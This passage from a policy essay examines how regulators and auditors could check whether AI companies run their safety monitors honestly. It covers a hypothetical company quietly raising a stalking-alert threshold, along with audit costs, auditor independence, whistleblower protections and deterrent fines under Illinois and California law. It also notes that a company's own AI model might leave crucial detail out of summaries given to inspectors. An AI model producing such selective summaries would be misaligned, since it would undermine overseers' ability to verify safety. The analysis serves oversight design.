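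Brundage and colleagues propose a full report for the board, executives and in some cases the regulator, with a redacted version for everyone else. A company could use redactions to hide a bad result, so the auditor should state publicly whether they were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues mention that METR read the unredacted version of one safety document and then made such a statement. The public report should also list anything the auditor asked to see and didn't get.

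Users have reason to object to having their sessions read. Nearly all of the 6,000 sessions in the stratified sample belong to innocent people, and a session that scores just below a stalking threshold may well come from someone looking for a lost parent or afraid of a former partner. To limit the intrusion, the inspector can work on the company's premises, take no copies and read sessions with the names removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, but a summary might leave out the detail that mattered, particularly if the company's own model wrote it.

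Inspectors also need stored data, but privacy is a reason to delete it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every session's score for a year and the text of about 2% of sessions for 90 days. Those would be the sessions that scored above 0.50, plus a random 10,000 of the others each day. The company should tell its users that it keeps this data.

### Who inspects, and who pays

An inspection this thorough would take months. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that it would cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a shorter audit lasting a few weeks to a few months. The shorter audit might well clear the dishonest company, because the auditors would rely heavily on what the company told them and couldn't detect a gap between its documents and its practice. The longer one should find the raised threshold, but it could still miss a deception that staff had kept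 up for years.

Internal auditors could match the logs and rerun the thresholds every month. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that in-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders but raise more doubts about independence. An outside inspector could therefore repeat a few of the internal auditors' checks once a year.

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have one every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. MS Law Group, which described the bill before the governor signed it, says auditors must judge whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so the audits probably won't cover a monitor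 that looks for stalkers.

An auditor also can't test a framework that promises nothing specific. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces in carrying out its law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that Illinois's law closely follows California's, so developers will probably write one framework for both states. If California asked for maximum miss rates, auditors in Illinois would then have something to measure. Under Europe's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators free access to test their models (Fortune, 2026), but an evaluator who can only query a model won't see the review budget.

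The auditor's financial dependence on the developer is a harder problem. In Illinois, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. That may not stop an audit firm from getting most of its income from one developer's fees. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a firm's independence is typically considered threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist firm could hardly stay below that.

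They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as other possible sources of money, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. For alert thresholds, a levy looks better than insurers, who care mainly about harms for which their customers are liable. The regulator could pay auditors from the levy and assign them from a public register, so that no auditor gained by pleasing a company. California has begun setting up a register under a new law that also bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

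Qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, and Stan reports that six large companies are due to hire auditors by December 31. But much of the inspection is ordinary audit work that an accountant can do, such as matching two sets of records, comparing dates and interviewing staff. Specialists are needed mainly to write the planted cases and rerun the monitor.

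### Staff who object

The engineer who ran the March 11 test knew about the problem months before any inspector would. The dissent field is useful only if an engineer in that position can write in it directly, nobody else can edit the entry, and the auditor automatically gets a copy. A named manager should have to reply by a fixed date.

Anonymity gives limited protection in a small team, because a manager with four reviewers can guess who complained. Objectors also need legal protection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's law includes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise AI safety concerns. A company should extend the same protection to reviewers who work for a contractor, since it could get rid of them by ending the contract.

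Some staff will object to every change to protect themselves, which will make serious warnings hard to pick out. Asking each objector for even a rough estimate of the extra harm would discourage this and give the inspector a prediction to check.

### Making the fine exceed the saving

If *S* is what a company saves by breaking the rules, *F* the fine and *q* the chance of detection, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when

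*qF* > *S*.

The dishonest company saved little because it had a cheap, honest way to reduce its alerts. Often a company won't have one. If this company could have complied only by reading all 20,180 alerts, raising the threshold would have saved it $40,900 a day, or about $15 million a year. If a regulator inspected one company in four each year and always found the problem, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to deter this. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins. At those odds, it would deter only savings below $250,000, which the company would make in about six days. The law would be a much stronger deterrent if a court counted each day as a separate violation.

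Raising the chance of detection is an alternative to very large fines, which can lead companies to report everything. With an inspection every year and an 80% chance of detection, the necessary fine falls to about $19 million. It falls much further if the company also has to hand back what it saved, as ING did. The condition then becomes

*F* > *S*(1 − *q*)/*q*,

which gives $45 million when the chance of detection is 25%, but only $3.75 million when it is 80%. Illinois's maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, so yearly inspections and repayment together would bring the necessary fine close to what a legislature has already accepted.

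These sums cover a single year. A company that escapes detection for five years has saved $75 million, so the repayment should cover the whole period. Detection also depends on the company's own records, so a company could make it less likely by deleting its scores or never testing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. A regulator could do the same with missing records and treat an untested threshold as if it had failed. It should also be lenient with a company that finds its own excess misses, reports them and lowers the threshold. Otherwise, the company would have little reason to run another test like the engineer's on March 11.
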